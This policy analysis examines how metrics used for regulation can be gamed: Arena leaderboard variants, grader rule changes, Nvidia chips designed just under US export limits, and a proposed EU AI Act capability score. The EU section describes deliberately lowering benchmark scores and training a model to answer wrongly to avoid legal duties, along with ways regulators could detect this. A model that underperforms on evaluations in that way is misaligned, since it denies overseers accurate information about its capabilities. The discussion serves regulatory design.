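The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena data made the model much better at the kind of request Arena visitors send, but not at answering exam questions. Some of this could be real improvement, since people outside the Arena also ask chatbots for help with code and emails. But a buyer would be wrong to take the higher win rate as a sign of greater knowledge.

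LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. But that correlation came from models trained in the usual ways, and it might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena questions. The effect would probably also be smaller for a large developer, which already has plenty of conversations from its own chatbot to train on. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can help a small model on Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many places any company gained in the rankings.

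### When the grader is wrong

Scores also change when testers change how they mark answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, originally gave Llama 4 Scout 36 points on its Intelligence Index, which combined seven tests. The Decoder reported that Scout's score rose to 43 after the company began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", while Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

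A rule about the wording of answers had accounted for six of the 13 points that originally separated the two models. If a law had set its threshold at 40 points, this correction would have made Scout subject to the law even though the model had not changed. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also have trained its model to word its answers in a way that the grader rejected.

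Artificial Analysis corrected this error within days, partly because Meta and its users had reason to complain that the score was too low. A developer hoping to avoid a legal duty would have no reason to report such an error. Regulators would have to find it themselves, for instance by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant it tested, with no option to withdraw one, and to limit each developer's private entries, for example to three at a time. The Arena did neither. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

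Arena agreed to treat scores from private testing more cautiously. It first planned to mark a new model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April 2026, applies a similar rule to every model tested anonymously before its release. The score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This is a sensible remedy for scores inflated by luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. It doesn't prevent a misleading headline on launch day, when most press coverage appears.

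The policy also requires a developer that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Meta could therefore no longer keep a customised Maverick on the leaderboard without releasing that version to the public. The Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

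The April 2026 policy let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. They could presumably have used it to ask for a style that voters like. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of Arena's policy that also covers AI agents, omits this permission. Both versions still allow developers to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't want.

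### From research project to business

The Arena became a large business during these arguments. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by the company's law firm, reports a second round in January 2026 that valued it at $1.7 billion. Felicis, a venture capital firm, and the University of California's investment arm led that round. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

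Arena makes money by selling evaluations. Its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $30 million in January to $100 million by June. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major AI laboratory used the leaderboard. The criticism of 2025 evidently did not drive developers or investors away.

Some developers the Arena ranks are probably also its customers, which would give it the same kind of conflict of interest as QS, the company that sold services to the Russian universities it ranked. No one appears to have published a test of whether paying customers do better on the Arena, and outsiders would find it hard to run one because the contracts are between private companies. The Arena publishes its rating code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but not the private tests developers use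 to choose their entries.

### If a law had used the ranking

If a law in April 2025 had imposed safety duties on the developer of any model in the Arena's top ten, the experimental Maverick would have qualified, but the released version, which anyone could download and modify, would not have. The ranking would also have been a poor guide to danger. Voters reward answers they enjoy, so a model can rise in the ranking by using more emoticons without becoming better at helping someone build a weapon.

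Such a law would also have changed Meta's incentives. Second place was good publicity, but if it had also brought expensive duties, Meta might have entered the plainer version. Developers had already put considerable effort into the ranking when only their reputation and sales depended on it. A law that rewarded a high rank, for instance by letting government departments buy only from the top ten, would have given them even more reason to customise their entries.

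On the other hand, a regulator could fine a company for testing one model and selling another, whereas the Arena can only criticise the company or remove the model from its list. The threat of punishment doesn't always prevent false reporting, as when American law schools sent false test scores to their own accreditor, but it would make a false written statement about a model much riskier.

But most of this conduct involved no false statement. Meta called its entry experimental, the Arena allowed private variants, and training on visitors' questions broke no rule. A law that banned only false reporting would not have prohibited these practices. To prevent them, the law would need to specify which version of a model counts, require developers to report every attempt, and have someone other than the developer test the released model on new questions.

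## AI chips designed to stay under US export limits

Since October 2022, US law has restricted sales to China of chips that reach certain performance figures. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has repeatedly designed chips that stay just below those figures so that it can sell them there. Meta, by contrast, wanted its Arena score to be as high as possible.

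### The two limits of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets the rules for exporting technology with military uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to stop China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to export any chip that reached both of two limits.

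One limit was on processing performance. The rule multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation, since operations on longer numbers take more work. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The other limit, on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

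Both numbers match the A100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 GB/s.

There was a reasonable case for requiring a chip to reach both limits. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training. A limit on processing alone would also have covered some graphics cards for computer games, which do a lot of arithmetic too. But the double test let a manufacturer escape the rule by reducing only one of the two figures, and it could choose the one that mattered less to its customers.

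### The A800 and H800

Nvidia stayed under the export limits by reducing connection speed. According to its published specifications, the A800 had the same processing performance as the A100 but a 400 GB/s connection. Nvidia then made the same change to the H100, the A100's much faster successor. The resulting H800 scored about 15,800 on the processing measure, more than three times the limit, but BIS did not restrict it because its connection also ran at 400 GB/s.

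Reuters reported on the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule came out. Nvidia said production had started in the third quarter, which was before the rule existed. Nvidia could start early because the government had sent it a letter in late August that restricted the A100 and H100 and described the two-part test. By March 2023, Nvidia had also introduced the H800.

Reuters reported in May 2023 that the H800 might take 10% to 30% longer than the H100 on some AI tasks and could double some costs. The H800's slower connection to other chips would make little difference on tasks that fit on one chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication between chips. It would have needed some of that work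 on H100s too, so the 20 units don't measure the performance lost to the limit. But the H800 was good enough to train a leading model, which the rule was meant to prevent.

### A second attempt in October 2023

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS dropped connection speed as a measure, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connection. It kept the processing limit of 4,800, under the new name "total processing performance" (TPP).

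The revised rule added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were as powerful together. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, well under 4,800. But the H100's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, and each smaller chip would have the same density. The rule would cover all eight because it restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

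BIS also created a middle category for weaker data-centre chips. Exporters could send these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. A chip below the limits for full restriction fell into this category if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately. The A800 had been on sale for about a year by then.

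### The H20

By 9 November, the press was reporting the specifications of a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line, and its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2, so not even the notification requirement applied to it. Nvidia had kept a large piece of silicon but greatly reduced its processing power, which lowers both figures. Sales began in 2024.

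These limits forced much larger cuts than the earlier ones. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it a poor chip for training large models. But neither limit covered memory. The H20 could read from its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100, and it kept the H100's 900 GB/s connection to other chips.

Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering questions. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, requires reading 70 GB per token. An H20 could do this about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be nearly 20% faster for a single user. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each read of the parameters then supports much more arithmetic.

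Nvidia also redesigned a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. The rule exempted chips not intended for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, but the 4090's was about 5,300. In late December 2023 Nvidia launched a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games.

The table compares the main data-centre chips with the limits that applied to them. The last two rows come from a 2026 rule that made licences easier to get.

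| Chip | Measured values | Limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Processing 4,992; connection 600 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | Processing 4,992; connection 400 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | Processing about 15,800; connection 400 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | TPP 2,368; density 2.9 | TPP 2,400; density 3.2 | Allowed until April 2025 |
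| H200 | TPP 15,832; memory 4,800 GB/s | TPP 21,000; memory 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | TPP 20,800; memory 6,000 GB/s | TPP 21,000; memory 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

### From the H20 ban to the present rules

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the H20 until 16 months later, under a different president, when it told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia told investors in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two, so the government was now restricting the qualities that Nvidia had kept.

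Designing a chip so close to the export limit was risky for Nvidia. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the licence requirement, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments because it had designed the chip for a single market.

In the summer of 2025, the government agreed to license the H20 after all, and on 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing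 performance, so the new policy was a major relaxation.

The table's figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit, but AMD hadn't designed it to stay under that limit. The chip was already on sale and the rule names it as an example, so BIS probably set the limit to keep the chip under it.

The January rule also makes it much harder to design a new chip to stay under the limit. It covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. A company's exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the amount of that chip it has shipped to American customers, measured by total processing performance. Under that cap, a company couldn't export any of a chip made only for China, like the A800, H800 or H20.

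Qualifying for a licence hasn't guaranteed sales. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that only a limited number of H200 chips had arrived because the Chinese government was restricting imports. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

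### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also get around the limits without a new chip, by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export. BIS's revised rule of October 2023 mentioned reports that Chinese companies were using foreign data centres and asked for comments on what to do.

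It closed most of this gap three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

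This rule also has a numerical threshold: it applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An operator might try to stay below that by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites, so the rule adds together data centres that are linked and share work. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Companies were getting advice on how to arrange their business around the threshold on the day it took effect.

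### Compliance or evasion?

Nvidia was open about the A800's design, telling Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. A company that designs a product to stay below a legal limit is complying with the law. Nobody accuses a toy maker of evasion for reducing the lead in its plastic parts to 95 parts per million when the limit is 100.

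The toy maker's case is simpler because lead itself is harmful, so less of it makes the toy safer. Connection speed was only a proxy for a chip's usefulness in training AI, and the A800 and H800 complied with the rule while largely defeating its purpose. The H20 is a better example of a limit that worked, because it gave Chinese buyers about 85% less processing performance than the H100, and BIS was mainly concerned with training. The H20 became more controversial partly because developers were increasingly improving results by having models reason at length before answering. This made fast memory more valuable, so the same limit covered less of what made a chip useful for AI.

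Stricter limits also have drawbacks. Fortune (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long complained that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. A government that accepts this argument might be content for companies to sell chips just below the line. It would then expect a new chip at 2,368, and would mainly need to decide whether such a chip is acceptable.

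BIS has unusual freedom to correct its limits because it can change export rules without first publishing a proposal for comment and can restrict a particular company's chip by letter. Even so, the A800 and the H20 each stayed on the market for about a year or more, while Nvidia had a new design ready within weeks. A legislature would probably take longer to change a number written into a statute.

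### How chips differ from AI models

A chip's performance is much easier to establish than a model's. The 2022 rule used the highest figures that the manufacturer gave in a manual or brochure, so a company that understated its chip's speed to satisfy BIS would have to understate it to customers too. Since January 2026, exporters using the case-by-case policy must also have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment.

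Companies complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that they could calculate the processing figure in several ways. BIS agreed and rewrote the formula in 2023. With a clear formula, engineers working from the same specification should get the same TPP, but scores for the same AI model can vary with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use.

The 2022 rule also counted the connection speed a chip was "programmable to have", so a manufacturer couldn't get under the limit by setting a fast chip to a slow speed. A law on AI models could likewise apply its threshold to the best score a model can get. However, nobody can work out that score from the model's design, and users may find prompts that raise it after the model's release.

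Nvidia had to make its chips worse in some respect to get under the export limits, and its customers received the weaker chips. An AI developer, by contrast, might be able to lower a model's test score and still sell its full capability. The chip cases are good evidence that companies will design products to fit a legal limit, but they probably understate how easily an AI developer could do so.

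## The EU AI Act's test for systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI developer can avoid legal duties by showing that its model is less capable than the best ones. The heaviest duties apply to systemic-risk models. A model is usually put in this class because it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

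This standard is relative, so a model can stop meeting it without changing. Article 51 requires the assessment to rest on suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", but it doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score.

For now, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release. The Act's drafters meant the threshold as a starting point. Their explanatory note, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces, calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for capability and says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

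### What the duties are

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they will often have to give notice before training begins.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the extra duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Developers of free, open-source models lose the exemptions they would otherwise have from some paperwork, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

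The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

Most of the affected developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, so they have already agreed to do much of this work. The incentive to stay out of the systemic-risk class is probably strongest for a smaller company near the threshold, which might have to hire a safety team and pay for tests it doesn't yet run.

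### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. One covers benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

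The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a developer can't calculate how much a lower benchmark score would help it avoid designation. A company whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. That evidence may be the release of stronger models by other companies, since several could appear in that time.

### A reason to present low scores

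A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations, so the argument is harder to make at 10^26.

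If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. Low scores therefore help the developer's case, and the developer also chose how to run the tests. A developer that notifies before training has no results and must rely on a forecast. A forecast of low scores is hard to disprove, because even honest predictions of a model's score on a particular benchmark are often wrong.

The developer has the burden of proof in a rebuttal, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers its case. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the evidence turns out to have been misleading. Safety measures don't count in favour of rebuttal. For example, a developer can't argue that its model is harmless because it refuses dangerous requests, since the Commission treats such refusals as a way of managing the risk.

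Rebuttal will matter more as training gets cheaper. When few models had passed 10^25 operations, most of them were among the most advanced. As ordinary models pass it too, more developers will have an honest case for exemption, and the Commission will have to distinguish them from developers making dishonest claims, without an official test for doing so.

### A proposed capability score

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how such a test might work. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended combining several benchmarks into one score. Their proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

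They begin by choosing benchmarks that are public, widely used and cheap to run. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. Their suggested set has six tests, but their worked example uses only four:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four.
- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each.
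- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The other two tests, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, measure how well a model works as an agent on longer software and machine-learning tasks. Developers would run only part of each to save money.

The next step is to test many models and put the results in a table. Hobbhahn and colleagues used 33 models. For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score from each model's score and divided by a measure of how widely the scores varied. This prevents a benchmark from dominating the result merely because its scores are more spread out.

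They then applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single sum can capture much of the difference between models. In this case the sum accounted for 69% of the variation, and the researchers interpret it as general capability. To get a model's score, a regulator would write each benchmark result as a fraction (0.75 for 75%), multiply it by that benchmark's weight, and add up the results.

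The formula's weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The score is the sum of the four benchmark results, each multiplied by its weight, minus 5.25.

GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because models' scores on it were closer together, so each percentage point means more. When the weights are adjusted for this, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each.

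Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to count and uses that model's score as the cut-off. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave a cut-off of 0.99. The table applies the formula to a model with invented scores.

| Benchmark | Invented score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 2.60 | 1.95 |
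| GPQA Diamond | 0.45 | 3.27 | 1.47 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| Total | | | 6.25 |
| Total minus 5.25 | | | 1.00 |

The invented model scores 1.00, just above the cut-off, so it would have high-impact capabilities. One more wrong answer on GPQA would lower its score to 0.988, below the cut-off.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version that uses a plain average, which they expect to be almost as accurate. That is probably true for most models, but not for those near the threshold. The invented model averages 63.75%, while GPT-4o averages 63.8% in their table, so the plain average would not flag the invented model, although the weighted formula does.

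Rounding can determine whether a model this close to the cut-off meets it. With the rounded weights above, GPT-4o's own results give a score of 0.98, which is below the cut-off they were used to set. A regulator could fix this by publishing the weights to more decimal places.

### What the score catches and compute misses

The best argument for a capability score is that it can catch strong models trained with little compute. The researchers' table contains a good example, although they don't discuss it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above GPT-4o. The model size and amount of data that DeepSeek published imply that the main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although Meta said it had trained the model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

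| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

If the law is meant to identify high-impact capabilities, the compute threshold misclassified both models. The Commission could have designated DeepSeek-V3 individually, but it would have needed some evidence of the model's abilities, which a standard benchmark score would provide.

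Compute thresholds also miss the gains from letting models reason at length before they answer, because that computation happens after training and doesn't count towards the 10^25 operations. Running a benchmark under realistic conditions would show the improvement.

The proposal would also limit the cost of testing, because developers already run many of these tests and weak models would skip most of them. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. One that passed would take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the suggested minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive agent tests.

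This screening saves money but makes the system easier to game. Suppose a developer deliberately holds its model to 64% on MMLU-Pro, when the model would get 90% on each of the other three tests. Its combined score would be 3.21, higher than that of any model in the researchers' table. The regulator would never see that score, because the developer could stop after the first test. A model is unlikely to have such uneven scores unless its developer is gaming the test, so a regulator could guard against this by running a second cheap test on a random sample of the models that fail the first.

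### How precise is the score?

Some of the benchmarks are short. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198). On a different 198 questions of the same kind, the model could easily have scored 77% or 83%. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 86%.

This uncertainty carries over to the combined score. For the invented model, GPQA Diamond contributes an error of about 0.12 and HumanEval, with 164 tasks, about 0.06. The other two benchmarks are much longer and add little. The combined error is about 0.13, but the model is only 0.01 above the cut-off, so it has a roughly even chance of counting as one of the world's most advanced models.

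Four of the other 32 models in the researchers' table score within two standard errors of GPT-4o. One of them, Mistral Large, scored 0.94 and would have crossed the threshold with about three more correct answers on GPQA Diamond. This margin somewhat overstates the problem, because all the models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered every model's score, including GPT-4o's.

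Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random errors to the scores and checking how much the models' ranking changed. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, about nine of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. At five points, about 23 did. The researchers concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes.

This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but the legal test depends on which side of a single threshold each model falls. The scores in the table run from −3.96 to 3.11, and no plausible error would put the weakest model above the strongest. Nearly all the legal disputes would be about the few models in the middle.

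The law could avoid some of these disputes by defining the score as the result on those exact 198 questions, just as an exam pass depends on the paper the student sat. The choice of questions would then not matter legally, but it would still affect how well the result reflects the model's abilities. A developer could also study the questions. Alternatively, the law could treat scores near the cut-off as inconclusive and require a longer test.

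### The need for a fixed test procedure

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers run it. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.0% on GPQA Diamond in its normal mode and 78.2% when it could reason at length first. Anthropic raised the score to 84.8% by generating many answers and using another model to pick the best. In the proposed formula, the difference between the lowest and highest score is worth 0.55, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

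Access to tools can also raise a model's score. A model that can run Python code, for instance, can solve some mathematics problems by trying every possible answer. On programming tasks, a second or third attempt gives the model a chance to fix its mistakes. Changes to the prompt, such as adding solved examples, can also raise the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the best results on MMLU-Pro came from set-ups with 32 such examples and eight attempts.

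The law would therefore need to specify how to run each test. The researchers suggest that models should reason step by step without being shown solved examples. Developers would run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs on each of the other question-and-answer tests. For agent tests, the model would get a command line, Python and a tool for editing code. The regulator could publish ready-made software so that everyone used the same set-up.

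These instructions don't specify how long a model may reason, which distorted one of the researchers' own results. DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length, scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. R1 ranked 31st of the 33 models, which would have exempted one of the strongest models of early 2025.

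The researchers acknowledged that this result was broken and described their table as a demonstration. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview. That score is almost certainly an error, or an estimate the researchers used to fill in a missing value. Such mistakes affect more than one model's rank, because the weights come from the same table.

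A standard procedure makes scores comparable, but it may fall behind how people use the models. If customers give a model better tools than the official test allows, its legal score will understate what it can do for them. The researchers accept this because they aim to compare models, not to find the limit of what each can do. That is reasonable for identifying the most advanced models, but less so for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

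The EU has made little progress towards an official procedure. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when most leading models score near its maximum, so it no longer separates them. This had already begun when the researchers tried their formula in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH level 5 and 97.0% on HumanEval, and the researchers thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer distinguished between the best models.

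Scores on GPQA Diamond soon neared the maximum too. The highest score in the researchers' table was 71.7%. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and a month later OpenAI reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a difference of fewer than three questions. Much stronger models have come out since, but the test leaves hardly any room for higher scores.

The combined score also has a maximum, 4.90, which a model would get by answering everything correctly. The formula could still separate weak models from strong ones, but the criterion in Article 3(64) is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which a saturated test can't measure.

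Newer benchmarks don't necessarily stay difficult for long either. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average rise of about three percentage points a month, although Fable's access to tools accounts for some of the difference. A legal cut-off of 50% would have covered no model at first and could have covered every leading model within two years.

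Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommended updating the benchmarks and cut-off every six months. They would replace a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum. That rule is probably too strict, because HumanEval would not count as saturated at 97%, even though the researchers suspected it was. Some benchmark questions also have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model might never score above 95%. The researchers would let the regulator lower the assumed maximum in such cases.

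Frequent updates would be difficult under EU law. The Commission can add benchmarks or change the thresholds by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the AI Act gives it. The European Parliament and member state governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. A new threshold could therefore already need replacing when it takes effect.

The choice of reference model would also be contentious. Nine of the 33 models in the researchers' table reached GPT-4o's score, but only two would have qualified if the reference had been o1-preview. The researchers said that by July 2025 a model such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. They left the decision to the regulator because it depends on how many companies the law should cover, which no statistical method can determine.

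### Could a developer fake a low score?

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose rules against training a model to do badly and testing it half-heartedly. The rules would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator followed the developer's stated method and got a much better result, the regulator's result would count.

Repeating the tests looks feasible. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. If each of the six benchmarks took the maximum of three days, testing 30 models would take 540 working days, or about two and a half years of one person's time. The unit has other work, but it could check a sample.

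A repeat test would catch a developer that had used a poor set-up, but not one that had trained its model to give wrong answers, because the model would give the regulator the same wrong answers. To detect this, the regulator would need secret questions of similar difficulty to the public ones. A model that did much better on the secret questions would look suspicious. The researchers suggest keeping such secret tests and also hope that employees would report cheating.

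They also expect developers to hesitate to score low on purpose, because a low score could put off customers. This was a fair point when the tests were new. But developers tend to stop advertising results on a benchmark once every serious competitor scores above 90%, and customers then stop looking at it. The regulator would have to keep choosing benchmarks that customers still cared about, or developers could score low without putting them off.

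### A second trigger for dangerous models

A general capability score is a poor measure of particular dangers. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and programming but unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion proposal for the Joint Research Centre, therefore recommends that a model could be classified as a systemic-risk model either because of its general capabilities or because safety tests show a tendency to cause harm.

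Every model would first take the general tests and some inexpensive checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that scored above a minimum, or that were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more thorough safety tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Experts would also try to provoke harmful behaviour that a fixed set of questions might miss.

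Vanschoren acknowledges that safety tests are less developed than capability tests. One survey he cites found 144 sets of safety questions, many very narrow. AILuminate, one of the broader tests, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and some of its questions are kept private to make cheating harder. Many models failed on more than 10% of its prompts, so its results could at least be used to distinguish between models.

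The second trigger is also hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weak model with one dangerous skill might fall outside the definition. The Commission could try to designate such a model under Annex XIII, but it would have to argue that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

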